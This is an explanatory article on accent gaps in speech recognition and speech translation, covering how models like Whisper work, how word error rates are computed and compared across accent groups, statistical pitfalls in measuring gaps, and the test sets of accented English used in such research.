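# Accent robustness of speech recognition and speech translation: how performance gaps between accent groups are measured and reduced

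## Accents and how machines recognise and translate speech

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns speech into text in the same language. Speech translation (ST) turns speech in one language into text or speech in another. Both make more errors with some accents than with others. The accent gap is the difference in error or quality between accent groups. Most of the research concerns English.

### Accent, dialect and first language

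An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, tied to region, social group or the speaker's first language. A dialect differs in words and grammar as well. The University of Sheffield's *Dialectology*, an introductory web page, notes that a bread roll is called a "bread-cake" in Yorkshire and an "oggie" in Cornwall. Northern Arizona University's *Language vs Dialect* illustrates differences in grammar by contrasting "He done did it" with "He did it". Everyone has an accent, including speakers of General American, which often passes for neutral but sounds distinctly American to an Australian.

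Native (L1) speakers of a language differ in accent by region, class and ethnicity. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven features that vary among L1 speakers of American English. Some speakers pronounce "pen" like "pin", drop the r in "car", or say "wif" for "with". Others still pronounce "cot" and "caught" differently where their neighbours have merged the two vowels.

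People who learned the language later (L2 speakers) carry over the sound system of their first language. *Speaking and Hearing With an Accent* (2021), a primer, gives the example of "have", which a French speaker may pronounce "av", because French has no h sound, and a German speaker "haf", because German words do not end in a v sound. Brazilian Portuguese does not allow words to begin with "st", so "stop" becomes "istop". Brazilian listeners who are played "istop" and then "stop" report hearing the same word twice, which suggests that the first language shapes what people hear as well as what they say. Difficulty controlling the tongue muscles is not the main cause of these pronunciations.

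### From sound wave to text

Suppose a speaker who pronounces "with" as "wif" and "pen" as "pin" takes two seconds to say "I wrote it with a pen". Whisper, a family of speech models that OpenAI released in 2022, illustrates how a modern recogniser would process this recording. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps.

The input is a waveform, a record of air pressure. Whisper uses 16,000 samples per second, so the two-second sentence becomes 32,000 numbers. Software divides the waveform into overlapping 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart, and measures the energy in 80 frequency bands in each window. The bands follow the Mel scale, which, like human hearing, is finer at low pitches than at high ones. The result is a log-Mel spectrogram, a picture of the sentence about 200 columns wide and 80 rows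 high. Vowels appear as concentrations of energy at particular frequencies, and this speaker's "pen" looks much like another speaker's "pin".

The spectrogram goes to the encoder, the part of the model that turns audio into internal numerical representations. Two small filtering layers first halve the number of columns to about 100. A stack of transformer layers then converts each column into a long list of numbers, and can use information from all the other columns to do so. The list for the vowel in "pen" therefore also reflects the sounds around it.

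The decoder turns these representations into text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) puts the step in a single line:

p_i = P(y_i | y_<i, h, c)

Here p_i is the set of probabilities for the next token y_i, y_<i is the text so far, h is the encoder's output, and c is a short prompt that specifies details such as the language and the task. Once the decoder has produced "I wrote it with a", the word "pen" is far more likely than "pin", whatever the vowel sounded like. Using likely word sequences can therefore help the decoder recognise an accented word, but it can also make the decoder replace a clearly pronounced but improbable word with a more likely one.

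### Three kinds of decoder

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) sorts recognisers into three generations by how much of this knowledge the decoder holds.

The oldest approach uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC). At each time step the model picks a character or a blank, and a rule then merges repeated characters and removes the blanks. Each choice is independent of the words already written. If a speaker says "pen" with the vowel of "pin", a plain CTC system is likely to write "pin", and it may well write "wif" for a "with" pronounced that way. CTC contains no language model, but engineers can add a separate one to re-rank the candidates.

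Whisper belongs to the second generation, the encoder-decoder models. Its decoder learned an implicit language model from the huge number of transcripts in its training data. This language model is strong enough to produce hallucinations, which are text with no basis in the audio. Many transcripts on the web include the speaker's name, for example, and early Whisper models added names that were plausible but almost always wrong. Radford and colleagues corrected this by briefly training the models further on transcripts without names.

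In the newest generation of speech recognisers, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen and IBM's Granite Speech, the decoder is a large language model (LLM). Unlike Whisper's decoder, it has already learned from large text collections and can work as a text model on its own (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *Open ASR Leaderboard*), though both are transformers that write one token after another. An adapter between the encoder and the LLM reshapes the audio representations into a form the LLM can use, and often compresses them. The LLM brings much more knowledge of language than Whisper's decoder has, but most of it comes from standard written English. Ginjala and colleagues tested whether this biases recognition against people who speak differently.

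All three kinds remain in use because they balance accuracy and speed differently. Nearly all the most accurate systems have transformer or LLM decoders, while NVIDIA's best CTC model processes 2,730 seconds of audio per second of computing, compared with 146 for Whisper large-v3. As of March 2026, the leaderboard, a public comparison of 86 systems, included 32 open models with Whisper-type transformer decoders, 26 with CTC and 12 with LLMs. Most of the rest use transducers, a fast relative of CTC.

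### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Most current recognisers learn in stages because transcribed speech is more expensive than untranscribed recordings. Pretraining gives a model general knowledge from a very large body of data. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller set chosen for a task, a domain or, in some accent research, a group of speakers.

Self-supervised pretraining needs no transcripts. In wav2vec 2.0, a model from Facebook AI, training hides about half of the time steps in a recording. For each hidden step, the model must pick the correct representation from a set that also contains 100 incorrect ones from elsewhere in the same recording. To do well, it has to learn how speech sounds follow one another. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, pretrained the model on 53,200 hours of audiobooks, then added an output layer and fine-tuned it with CTC on only ten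 minutes of transcribed speech. With help from a separate language model, it reached a word error rate (WER), roughly the number of word errors per hundred words spoken, of 4.8% on the easier part of LibriSpeech, a standard test of audiobook readings.

OpenAI instead pretrained Whisper with weak supervision, using 680,000 hours of internet audio that already had transcripts. The supervision is weak because nobody checked the transcripts one by one, although automatic filters removed many bad ones, including text that looked like the output of other recognisers. A later version was trained on 5 million hours of audio, and according to *DiCoW* (2025), an earlier Whisper model had transcribed 4 million of them. Whisper learns to produce text during pretraining, so it works without fine-tuning, whereas a self-supervised encoder cannot transcribe speech until someone trains a decoder for it.

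A low error rate on audiobooks is a poor guide to how well a model recognises other speakers. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Both had a word error rate of 2.7% on clean LibriSpeech recordings. On Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers, the rate was 29.9% for wav2vec 2.0 and 9.0% for Whisper. On interviews with African American speakers, it was 35.6% for wav2vec 2.0 and 16.2% for Whisper. Radford and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on a single dataset makes a model rely on quirks of that dataset. The comparison cannot confirm this, because the two models also differ in decoder and in the amount and variety of their training data.

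### Three ways to translate speech

Large models pretrained on speech, such as Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T, are called speech foundation models, and many can translate as well as transcribe. Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025) compare current designs in *The Effectiveness of Speech Modality Integration into LLMs*.

In a cascade, a recogniser writes a transcript and a separate model translates it. Each part can learn from the plentiful data available for its own task, but the translator receives only the transcript, so if the recogniser writes "pin" for "pen", the translator will translate "pin". Direct translation uses one model to translate the audio without a transcript. This avoids passing on transcription errors, but it needs recordings paired with translations, which are scarce.

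A SpeechLLM connects an audio encoder, often taken from a speech foundation model, to a general-purpose LLM that can then translate speech or perform other tasks on instruction. It is built like the recognisers with LLM decoders described above, and some models both recognise and translate speech.

### How the accent gap became widely known

Researchers had measured dialect and gender differences in YouTube's automatic captions by 2017. In March 2020, a study by Koenecke, Nam and colleagues brought racial differences in speech recognition to wide public attention. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on short snippets of recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. There were 2,141 snippets for each group, matched on the speaker's age and gender and on length. The average WER was 35% for Black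 speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system did best, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's did worst, at 45% and 23%. These averages understate the practical difference. If a transcript with more than half its words wrong is useless, 23% of the transcripts for Black speakers were useless, compared with 1.6% for white speakers.

Many of the Black speakers used African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar ("he a pastor" for "he's a pastor") and pronunciation. Recognisers of that period usually had an acoustic model and a language model, loosely the forerunners of the encoder and decoder, and Koenecke and colleagues examined both to find out whether pronunciation or grammar caused the errors. They ruled out missing vocabulary because 98 to 99% of the words spoken by either group appeared somewhere in the systems' output. They could not inspect the companies' language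 models, so they used public ones such as GPT-2 instead. These models gave "he a pastor" a much lower probability than the standard wording, but on average they predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better than the white speakers'.

The most telling test used 206 matched short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that Black and white speakers had both said in identical words. WER was still higher for Black speakers, ranging from about 1.5 times the white speakers' rate with Google's system to 2.3 times with Apple's. Because the wording was the same, differences in pronunciation and rhythm probably explain the gap, which would make this study of race and dialect largely evidence about accent. Koenecke and colleagues thought the likely cause was too little audio from Black speakers in the training data.

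Even when the two groups spoke identical phrases, region could explain part of the difference in error rates, because the white speakers all came from California and the Black speakers from North Carolina, Washington DC and Rochester, New York. Koenecke and colleagues respond that errors rose with the density of dialect features. In Rochester, where speakers used few of these features, the median error rate was 20%, close to that of white speakers in Sacramento. In Princeville, North Carolina, where speakers used the most, it was 38%. Princeville is also the only site whose interviews were recorded on cassette tape, which makes the comparison less certain, although Washington, where interviews were recorded digitally, falls between the two sites in both dialect density and error rate.

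Press coverage brought the result to readers well outside the field. In Scientific American's *Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias*, a writer described having to Americanise her name before Siri would recognise it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and what companies disclosed about them, still lists the finding under unequal performance, as a problem that the providers did not disclose beforehand or afterwards.

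Recognisers have become much more accurate since the 2020 study. By March 2026 the best average WER on the Open ASR Leaderboard's English tests was 5.42%, compared with 7.44% for Whisper large-v3, which was once among the leaders. Those tests use different recordings from the 2020 study, so the numbers do not measure progress for the same speakers. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) find in *Connecting the Dots* that newer systems often come close to 0% on mainstream US English while gaps for other accents remain.

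Recognition errors affect people who dictate messages, rely on captions or speak to a call centre's automated line, and also many who never chose to use the technology. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* describes the use of speech recognition in doctors' notes, courtroom transcripts, school reading tests and the scoring of job interviews. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a research review, reports that commercial systems in clinical settings misheard or invented filler words more often for Black speakers. In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), African American users said that repeated failures made them feel "othered".

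## Counting word errors and comparing accent groups

Published accent gaps nearly always start from the word error rate of each group. The formula is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substitutions (wrong words), D is the number of deletions (missing words) and I is the number of insertions (extra words). N is the number of words in the reference, a transcript that people have written or checked.

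Suppose the speaker whose "pen" sounds like "pin" says "she put the red pen back on the kitchen table", and a recogniser writes "she put the red pin back on kitchen table top". Lined up, the two texts look like this:

| Reference | she | put | the | red | pen | back | on | the | kitchen | table | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | she | put | the | red | pin | back | on | – | kitchen | table | top |

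There is one error of each type in a ten-word sentence, so the WER is 3/10, or 30%.

Software has to find this alignment before it can count anything. Comparing the texts position by position would give the wrong answer, because after the missing "the" every word sits one place too early and the count comes to four. Scoring programs look instead for the alignment that needs the fewest edits, known as the Levenshtein alignment, by filling in a grid. Let E(i, j) be the smallest number of edits that turns the first i words of the reference into the first j words of the output. Then

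E(i, j) = min[ E(i−1, j) + 1, E(i, j−1) + 1, E(i−1, j−1) + c ]

where c is 0 if word i of the reference matches word j of the output, and 1 if it does not. The three options are a deletion, an insertion, and a match or substitution. The last cell of the grid holds the total, and the path that led to it gives the type of each error. The alignment uses only the two texts, never the audio. If a recogniser drops a sentence and invents another, the program pairs off unrelated words as substitutions, so the total is more trustworthy than the split into types.

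WER can exceed 100%, because N counts only the words in the reference and the number of insertions has no limit. If someone says "call mum" and the recogniser outputs "thank you for watching", the two substitutions and two insertions give a WER of 200%. The WER of a whole accent group can also exceed 100%. Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025) tested Whisper on English conversations between speakers with 26 different accents in *Towards Fair ASR for Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*. For the large model, the gap between the groups with the lowest and highest WER was 114 percentage points. WER can't be negative, so the highest must have been above 100%.

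### Which differences count as errors

Before scoring, researchers usually normalise both texts, which means removing differences they do not want to count. Their choices can change WER by more than many of the gaps between accent groups. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) compared eleven dictation systems, two of them in two settings, on English messages that one speaker read aloud. In a quiet room, error rates ranged from 3.9% to 13.6% when capital letters and punctuation were ignored, and from 8.8% to 22.8% when both were scored. The researchers also counted "seven" in place of "7" as an error, while many public benchmarks convert numbers to a common form first.

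Word error counts also depend on the choice of reference transcript. Mansoor and colleagues kept both the script the speaker meant to read and a transcript of what the speaker actually said, including repetitions and self-corrections. The two differed by 4.2% of words. A system that leaves out repetitions and self-corrections scores better against the script than against the transcript.

Text normalisation matters most for accent research when groups differ in wording as well as pronunciation. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Fair-Speech, a set of voice commands from 593 people in the United States, with transcripts that keep colloquial words and repetitions as spoken. If a speaker says "gonna" and the recogniser outputs "going to", scoring counts one substitution and one insertion unless the normaliser treats the two as equal.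 If it doesn't, a group that uses such forms more often will have a higher WER even if the recogniser made no recognition mistakes.

Reference transcripts also contain mistakes. A linguist who checked 200 of the Fair-Speech transcripts found an error rate of 1.47%. That hardly affects a WER of 15%, but it matters a good deal for the low WERs that the best systems achieve on the best-served groups. For example, Ginjala and colleagues measured a WER of 2.79% for white speakers in Fair-Speech with the larger Qwen3-ASR model. A ratio with such a small denominator depends heavily on the quality of the transcripts.

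### Averaging over words, recordings or speakers

A group's WER has to combine many recordings, and there is more than one way to do it. The usual method pools all the words. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, write it as

WER = Σ e_s / Σ m_s

where e_s is the number of errors in recording s and m_s is the number of words in its reference. Long recordings and talkative people count for more.

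An accent group might have two speakers. One says 900 words, of which the recogniser gets 45 wrong (5%). The other says 100 words, of which it gets 30 wrong (30%). Pooling their words gives a word error rate (WER) of 75/1,000, or 7.5%, while averaging the two speakers' rates gives 17.5%. Averaging over recordings can also distort the result, because a single mistake in a two-word command counts as a 50% error rate.

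Pooling gives the number of errors to expect per hundred words of the test set. The speaker average weights each speaker equally to show how well the system serves the group's members, which is usually closer to what people mean by fairness.

The same choice returns when researchers summarise several accents in one figure. A micro-average pools all the words, so the largest group dominates. A macro-average gives every group equal weight:

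Macro-average WER = (1/|G|) Σ WER(g), summed over the |G| groups

Swain and colleagues define the macro-average as their measure of overall accuracy, but they call the figures micro-averages in the caption of their main results and use both terms in their discussion. Readers therefore cannot tell how much weight the smaller accent groups have in those figures.

### Measures of the gap

Once researchers have a WER for each accent group, they report the gap in at least five ways. The table shows these measures for two imaginary systems and two accents. System A has a WER of 4% for one accent and 8% for the other. System B has 20% and 26%.

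| Measure | How to compute it | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | highest WER − lowest WER | 4 points | 6 points |
| Relative difference | absolute difference / lowest WER | 100% | 30% |
| Max/min ratio | highest WER / lowest WER | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Worst-group WER | highest WER | 8% | 26% |
| Spread (mean absolute deviation) | average distance of the groups from their mean | 2 points | 3 points |

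System A looks worse on the relative difference and the ratio but better on all the other measures, and speakers of either accent would be better off with it.

Relative differences need particular care because some authors divide by the lower WER and others by the higher. With the larger Qwen3-ASR model, Ginjala and colleagues report WERs of 8.45% for Black speakers and 2.79% for white speakers in Fair-Speech, and they divide by the lower figure to get a relative gap of 203%. Veliche and colleagues divide by the higher WER, and their method would give a gap of 67% for the same two figures.

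Ginjala and colleagues prefer the max/min ratio because it does not depend on the overall level of error. But the ratio changes depending on whether one counts errors or correct words. Ignoring insertions, System A gets 96% and 92% of words right, a ratio of 1.04, while System B gets 80% and 74% right, a ratio of 1.08. System B is therefore less equal when correct words are counted.

The ratio also compares only the groups with the highest and lowest WERs, which may not be the two that a reader has in mind. With Whisper large-v3, the ratio across seven ethnic groups in Fair-Speech was 3.13, but the ratio between Black and white speakers was only 1.09, with WERs of 10.25% and 9.42%. Another group had the lowest WER, at about 3.3%.

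Two groups can also have similar error rates because the system serves both badly, which Ginjala and colleagues call "low-accuracy parity". The wav2vec 2.0 model they tested had the smallest ratio of their nine systems, at 1.58, but its WER for Black speakers was 41.6%, which implies about 26% for the best-served group. Low accuracy keeps the ratio small partly because WER cannot go far beyond 100% unless the recogniser inserts many words, so a system with a WER of 50% for its best-served group can hardly have a ratio much above 2. When Ginjala and colleagues blanked out 30% of the audio, the ratio across ethnic groups fell for every model, although recognition got worse for everyone.

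In *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Roll and Graham tested ten models on more than 300 varieties of English and found that the relative disparity for L2 speakers grew as models became larger and better at L1 English. The relative gap can grow even when recognition improves for L2 speakers. If WER falls from 5% to 2% for L1 speakers and from 10% to 6% for L2 speakers, the ratio rises from 2 to 3, but the absolute gap shrinks from 5 points to 4 and L2 speakers see 40% fewer errors.

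A system can also have a lower average WER than another system but a wider gap between accents. In tests by Swain and colleagues, before any fine-tuning, Whisper's large model had an average WER of 58.3% and SeamlessM4T's large model had 65.3%, but the absolute gap between the best and worst accents was 114 points for Whisper and 53 for SeamlessM4T. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting each group's WER together with a relative measure, which lets readers calculate the other measures.

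### Why the number of speakers matters

A test set includes only some of the people who have a given accent, so a measured gap may be due to chance in who took part. To account for this, researchers usually report a 95% confidence interval, most often computed with the bootstrap. A program draws items at random from the original test set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original, and then recomputes the gap. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the gap is expressed as a ratio and the interval excludes 1, researchers call the gap statistically significant.

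The method goes wrong if the program draws recordings as though they were independent. Fifty recordings from one person share a voice, an accent and often a microphone, so they provide a lot of information about that person but little about other people with the same accent.

Liu, Veliche and Peng used a simulation to measure how often a bootstrap shows a false gap between groups when it does not account for which speaker made each recording. They created two groups with the same true error rate of about 5%, each with 5,000 ten-word recordings, and made recognition easier for some speakers than for others. In the most varied version, a speaker one standard deviation above the average produced about 49% more errors. A correct 95% interval should show a false gap about 5% of the time. The bootstrap's intervals showed one 14.9% of the time with 500 speakers in each group, and 42.6% of the time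 with 100 speakers in each group and the same number of recordings.

One remedy is to draw whole speakers, each with all of their recordings. No method can estimate variation across speakers from a test with only one speaker. Mansoor and colleagues, whose main English results come from one reader, point out that their intervals describe variation across messages, not across speakers.

### Adjusting for speakers and other differences

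Liu and colleagues propose a second remedy, a mixed-effects Poisson regression on the number of errors in each recording:

log λ_ij = log N_ij + μ_f(i) + r_i + θ·x_ij

Here λ_ij is the expected number of word errors in recording j by speaker i, and N_ij is the number of words in its reference. Including log N_ij makes expected errors proportional to the reference's length. The quantity of interest is μ_f(i), the effect of the speaker's group. Each speaker also has an offset r_i, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero whose width the regression estimates from the data. The list x_ij holds other factors that might affect recognition, such as the speaker's age or background noise, and θ holds their weights.

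A "mixed-effects" model combines fixed effects, such as the group, with random effects for the speakers. The Poisson distribution suits counts with no upper limit, such as word errors. The effects are on a log scale, so exp(μ_A − μ_B) is the ratio of the two groups' WERs after the adjustments. If μ_A − μ_B is 0.69, group A has about twice the error rate of group B. In the simulation above, this regression produced false gaps about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate.

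The other factors need the same attention. In another simulation, Liu and colleagues compared two equally well-served groups, but a recording condition that raised errors by about 11% affected 90% of the recordings in one group and 10% in the other. Comparing raw WERs produced a false gap in 83.3% of runs, while the regression produced one in 5.1%. The 2020 study of Black and white speakers dealt with this problem by matching snippets, but it had to discard those without a match. Regression keeps all the data, but it can adjust only for factors that were documented.

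Adjustment can change the conclusion. Veliche and colleagues applied the regression to a Meta model trained on more than two million hours of social media video:

| Comparison in Fair-Speech | Pooled WERs | Ratio from pooled WERs | Ratio from regression (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White speakers / Black speakers | 4.03% / 4.90% | 0.82 | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) |
| Hispanic speakers / Black speakers | 5.09% / 4.90% | 1.04 | 0.54 (0.47–0.62) |
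| L2 speakers / L1 speakers | 4.71% / 4.66% | 1.01 | 0.82 (0.71–0.94) |

Hispanic speakers had the highest pooled WER of the seven ethnic groups, and first language made no difference. In the regression, however, the error rate for Hispanic speakers was about half that for Black speakers, and L2 speakers had a lower error rate than L1 speakers. Veliche and colleagues do not explain the change, but a likely reason is that a few people with very high error rates can dominate a pooled figure, while the regression's speaker term limits their influence. The regression they describe contains only the group and the speaker, so other differences between groups may still affect its results. For instance, men supplied far more of the Black speakers' recordings than women did, and men's error rate was 1.39 times women's.

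The regression can also help to separate accent from dialect. Liu and colleagues add a numerical summary of each sentence's wording to x_ij. If a gap remains after this adjustment, pronunciation or rhythm probably contributes to it. The adjustment is useful for diagnosing a gap but risky as the final measure of fairness, because speakers of a dialect do use different words and grammar. A system that makes errors on those words serves the speakers poorly, whatever the adjusted ratio is.

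A newer version by the same lead author, *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (Liu, 2026), keeps the Poisson distribution for insertions but uses a binomial distribution for substitutions and deletions, which cannot outnumber the words in the reference. It takes its summary of the wording from the model whose fairness it measures.

Liu applied this method to gender differences in LibriSpeech, using Qwen2-Audio, an audio language model from Alibaba. On the easier recordings, men's WER was 0.72 times women's, with an interval of 0.55 to 0.94. Allowing for speaker effects changed the ratio to 0.78 and the interval to 0.60 to 1.01, which just includes 1, so the difference was no longer significant. On the harder recordings, men's WER was 1.16 times women's. This difference was also significant before allowing for speaker effects, but not after.

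Liu concludes that speakers and sentence content, more than gender, produced the original gaps. The two raw results went in opposite directions, which supports that conclusion. But the intervals are too wide to rule out a gender difference. With 40 speakers in one set and 33 in the other, the data on the easier set are consistent with anything from men having 40% fewer errors to no gap. Many accent groups have far fewer speakers.

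### The worst of many small groups

Studies of accent often compare ten or twenty groups and report the gap between the best and the worst. Chance makes this gap too large, because some groups happen to include speakers who are easier to recognise and others speakers who are harder, and choosing the best and worst groups selects for these chance differences.

Suppose 26 accent groups all have a true WER of 15%, and each group's measured WER has a standard error of 3 points, with errors that follow a bell curve. Although the true gap is zero, the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured WERs is about 12 points, and the highest is about 2.3 times the lowest. The expected gap is about 9 points with ten groups and a little over 3 with two.

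Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the problem affects all the usual summaries of group differences, including max-min differences, ratios and average deviations. For the variance between groups they derive the exact size of the error:

expected measured variance = true variance + (1/K) Σ σ_k²

K is the number of groups and σ_k is the standard error of the score for group k. The second term is never negative and is larger when groups are small. For word errors, σ_k has to reflect the number of speakers, so a group with thousands of recordings from three people still counts as small.

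An ordinary bootstrap does not solve this, because each resampled data set keeps the noise in the original sample and adds more from the resampling, so the whole interval is too high. Lum and colleagues propose a "double-corrected" variance estimate that subtracts both sources of noise. On a standard income data set, differences between groups were significant under the usual methods but not under the corrected estimate.

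Ginjala and colleagues report only groups with at least 50 recordings, which reduces the noise but excludes the least represented speakers from the assessment. Such noise alone can't plausibly explain Whisper's 114-point gap, but a difference of only a few points between two systems' max-min gaps across 26 accents means little.

Testing every pair of groups also risks false positives. Eight accents make 28 pairs, and even if no real differences existed, one or two would be expected to look significant at the usual 5% level. Mansoor and colleagues use a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

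### What word error rate leaves out

WER counts all errors equally, whatever their kind or consequences. In a dictation of eleven sentences, a WER of 9% could mean one wrong word in each sentence or one whole sentence missing. In tests by Mansoor and colleagues, Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost identical WERs on English read in a quiet room, at 7.4% and 7.3%. When the speaker whispered, their WERs were 34.7% and 8.8%, and Zoom's was higher mostly because it left out 28% of the words. Two accent groups with equal WERs could also have different problems, such as misspelt names in one and missing sentences in the other. Reporting substitutions, deletions and insertions separately makes such differences easier to see.

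WER also gives every word the same weight. If a customer says "please transfer fifty pounds to Priya", a transcript that omits "please" has the same WER as one that replaces "fifty" with "fifteen", but only the second error would change the amount sent. Some researchers therefore measure accuracy on the words that matter for a task, such as names, amounts or commands. Mansoor and colleagues, for example, record a name error whenever a word of a name in the reference is missing from the transcript. Such scores are closer to what users care about, but each study has to choose its own list of critical words, which makes results hard to compare.

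Even a perfect transcript does not guarantee equal treatment. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports a University of Washington study in which Google's and OpenAI's models gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than American and British speakers, although all of them read the same script.

Character error rate (CER) applies the WER formula to characters instead of words. In the sentence about the kitchen table, "pin" for "pen" counts as one error, the missing "the" adds four with its space, and the extra "top" adds another four. With 45 characters in the reference, the CER is 20%, compared with a WER of 30%. Researchers need CER for languages such as Mandarin, whose writing has no spaces between words. In English, it separates near misses from complete failures, but the number of wrong letters is a poor measure of how serious an error is, since "now" and "not" differ by only one.

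Phoneme error rate (PER) counts errors in phonemes, the units of sound that can distinguish one word from another, like the vowels in "pen" and "pin". It applies to systems that transcribe speech in the International Phonetic Alphabet instead of ordinary spelling. Although PER seems well suited to accents, the score depends on which pronunciation is used as the reference. If a speaker says "wif" for "with" and the system transcribes it exactly, scoring against the standard pronunciation counts that accurate transcription as an error.

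Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, tried to remove this penalty. Their "Soft PER" ignores substitutions between similar sounds, using two sets of rules. The first groups 254 sounds into 62 classes by merging phonemes that differ in only one of 34 articulatory features, and treats sounds in the same class as equal. The second lists 90 pairs of sounds that count as equal only in particular languages.

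They tested two phonetic transcription models, ZIPA and WhisperIPA, on voice commands from speakers in the United States. Six groups were L1 speakers from different American regions, and two were L2 speakers from Latin America and Asia. Error rates hardly differed among the regional groups, but both L2 groups had higher rates than nearly all of them. The Latin American speakers had the highest error rates. With ZIPA, their PER was 5.7 percentage points above the overall average and their Soft PER was 3.7 points above it. With WhisperIPA, the gaps were 6.3 and 3.4 points. Reducing the penalty for confusing similar sounds therefore cut these speakers' absolute gap by between a third and a half, but the order of the groups stayed much the same.

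Saha and colleagues infer that the remaining gap includes recognition errors that their rules do not cover, but it could instead reflect faithful transcriptions counted as errors. They had no phonetic transcripts by human listeners, so software generated the references from the written text, usually in a standard pronunciation. Soft PER makes allowances only for substitutions. A Brazilian speaker's "istop" for "stop" adds a vowel, so a model that transcribed it faithfully would still be marked wrong. The rules may also be too lenient in places, because sounds that differ in several features can end up in one class through a chain of intermediate sounds, which makes Soft PER miss real mistakes.

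The rules also favour English. In a separate test of eleven languages, they did not change the scores for seven, including Arabic, Hindi and Tamil. Transcripts by phoneticians who listened to each speaker would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the models, but they are expensive.

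## Test sets of accented speech and what they show

No test set isolates accent completely. Having every speaker read the same text rules out wording as the cause of a gap between accent groups, but some people read English aloud less fluently than they speak it. Recordings of free speech are closer to everyday use, but the groups may then differ in vocabulary, grammar and subject as well as pronunciation.

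The table lists the collections roughly from most to least controlled. EdAcc is short for *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus*. The last row is a set of role-played customer-service calls that Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) introduced in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*.

| Test set | Size | Accents | Speech | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Accent Archive | 3,038 recordings | 392 first languages | One passage, read aloud | First language |
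| L2-ARCTIC | 24 speakers, about an hour each | 6 first languages | Read sentences, plus a short picture story | First language |
| ALLSSTAR | 102 L2 and 26 L1 speakers | 21 first languages, plus English | Read sentences and passages, some free speech | First language |
| OpenSLR83 | 17,877 recordings | 6 regions of the UK and Ireland | Varied sentences, read aloud | Region |
| Common Voice (English, version 7.0) | 2,015 hours, over 75,000 speakers | Many, most often US | Varied sentences, read aloud | Optional self-description |
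| Fair-Speech | 593 speakers | US residents, 111 of them L2 speakers | Voice commands in the speaker's own words | Self-reported ethnicity and first language |
| CORAAL | 159 hours | African American, several regions | Interviews | Ethnicity and place |
| EdAcc | Almost 40 hours | Wide range of L1 and L2 varieties | Video calls between friends | Each speaker's language history |
| AppTek | 156 speakers, 129 hours | 14 | Role-played calls | Self-report, checked by reviewers |

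### One text for every speaker

Everyone in the Speech Accent Archive reads the same 69-word passage, which begins "Please call Stella". Some of its words are hard for learners, such as "spoons" and "snow", which start with consonant pairs like the one that leads Brazilian speakers to say "istop" for "stop". Speakers get a minute to look over the passage and ask about unfamiliar words, according to Metzger and colleagues, who used the archive to compare 16 recognisers. Because the words never change, researchers can compare a Korean and a Turkish speaker word by word. But many different people made the recordings, so sound quality and procedure vary. The passage is also so short that one wrong word adds 1.4 percentage points to a speaker's WER.

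L2-ARCTIC and ALLSSTAR have more text but fewer speakers. L2-ARCTIC has two men and two women for each of six first languages: Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish and Vietnamese. Its sentences come from out-of-copyright books. ALLSSTAR has about five speakers per first language, who read short sentences and extracts from *The Little Prince* and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. With groups this small, one unusually clear or unclear speaker can change an accent's rank.

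The speakers in both collections are also university students in the United States, with average ages of 29 and 23.5. They needed enough English to study there, so the gaps are probably larger for people who have studied less English.

In the unscripted part of L2-ARCTIC, 22 of the speakers describe a picture story about a suitcase. This part has no native (L1) speaker for comparison, so a researcher on Metzger's team recorded the story too. The team's L1 score for unscripted speech therefore comes from one person.

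Another difficulty, Beck and colleagues warn, is that tests based on existing written text can favour recognisers whose language models were trained on that text. An LLM decoder has almost certainly been trained on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and may complete a sentence from it that it could not have recognised from the sound alone. That would make the accent gap look smaller than it is in ordinary speech. However, using a well-known text does not reliably help the recogniser. When a speaker of Nkore, a Ugandan language, read "draw me a sheep" from *The Little Prince*, NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen transcribed it as "turn me a say".

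### Different sentences, read or made up

A collection with many different sentences covers more vocabulary and keeps any single word from dominating the score, but one accent group may get harder sentences than another. In a collection as large as Common Voice, these differences should mostly average out, except for accents with only a few speakers.

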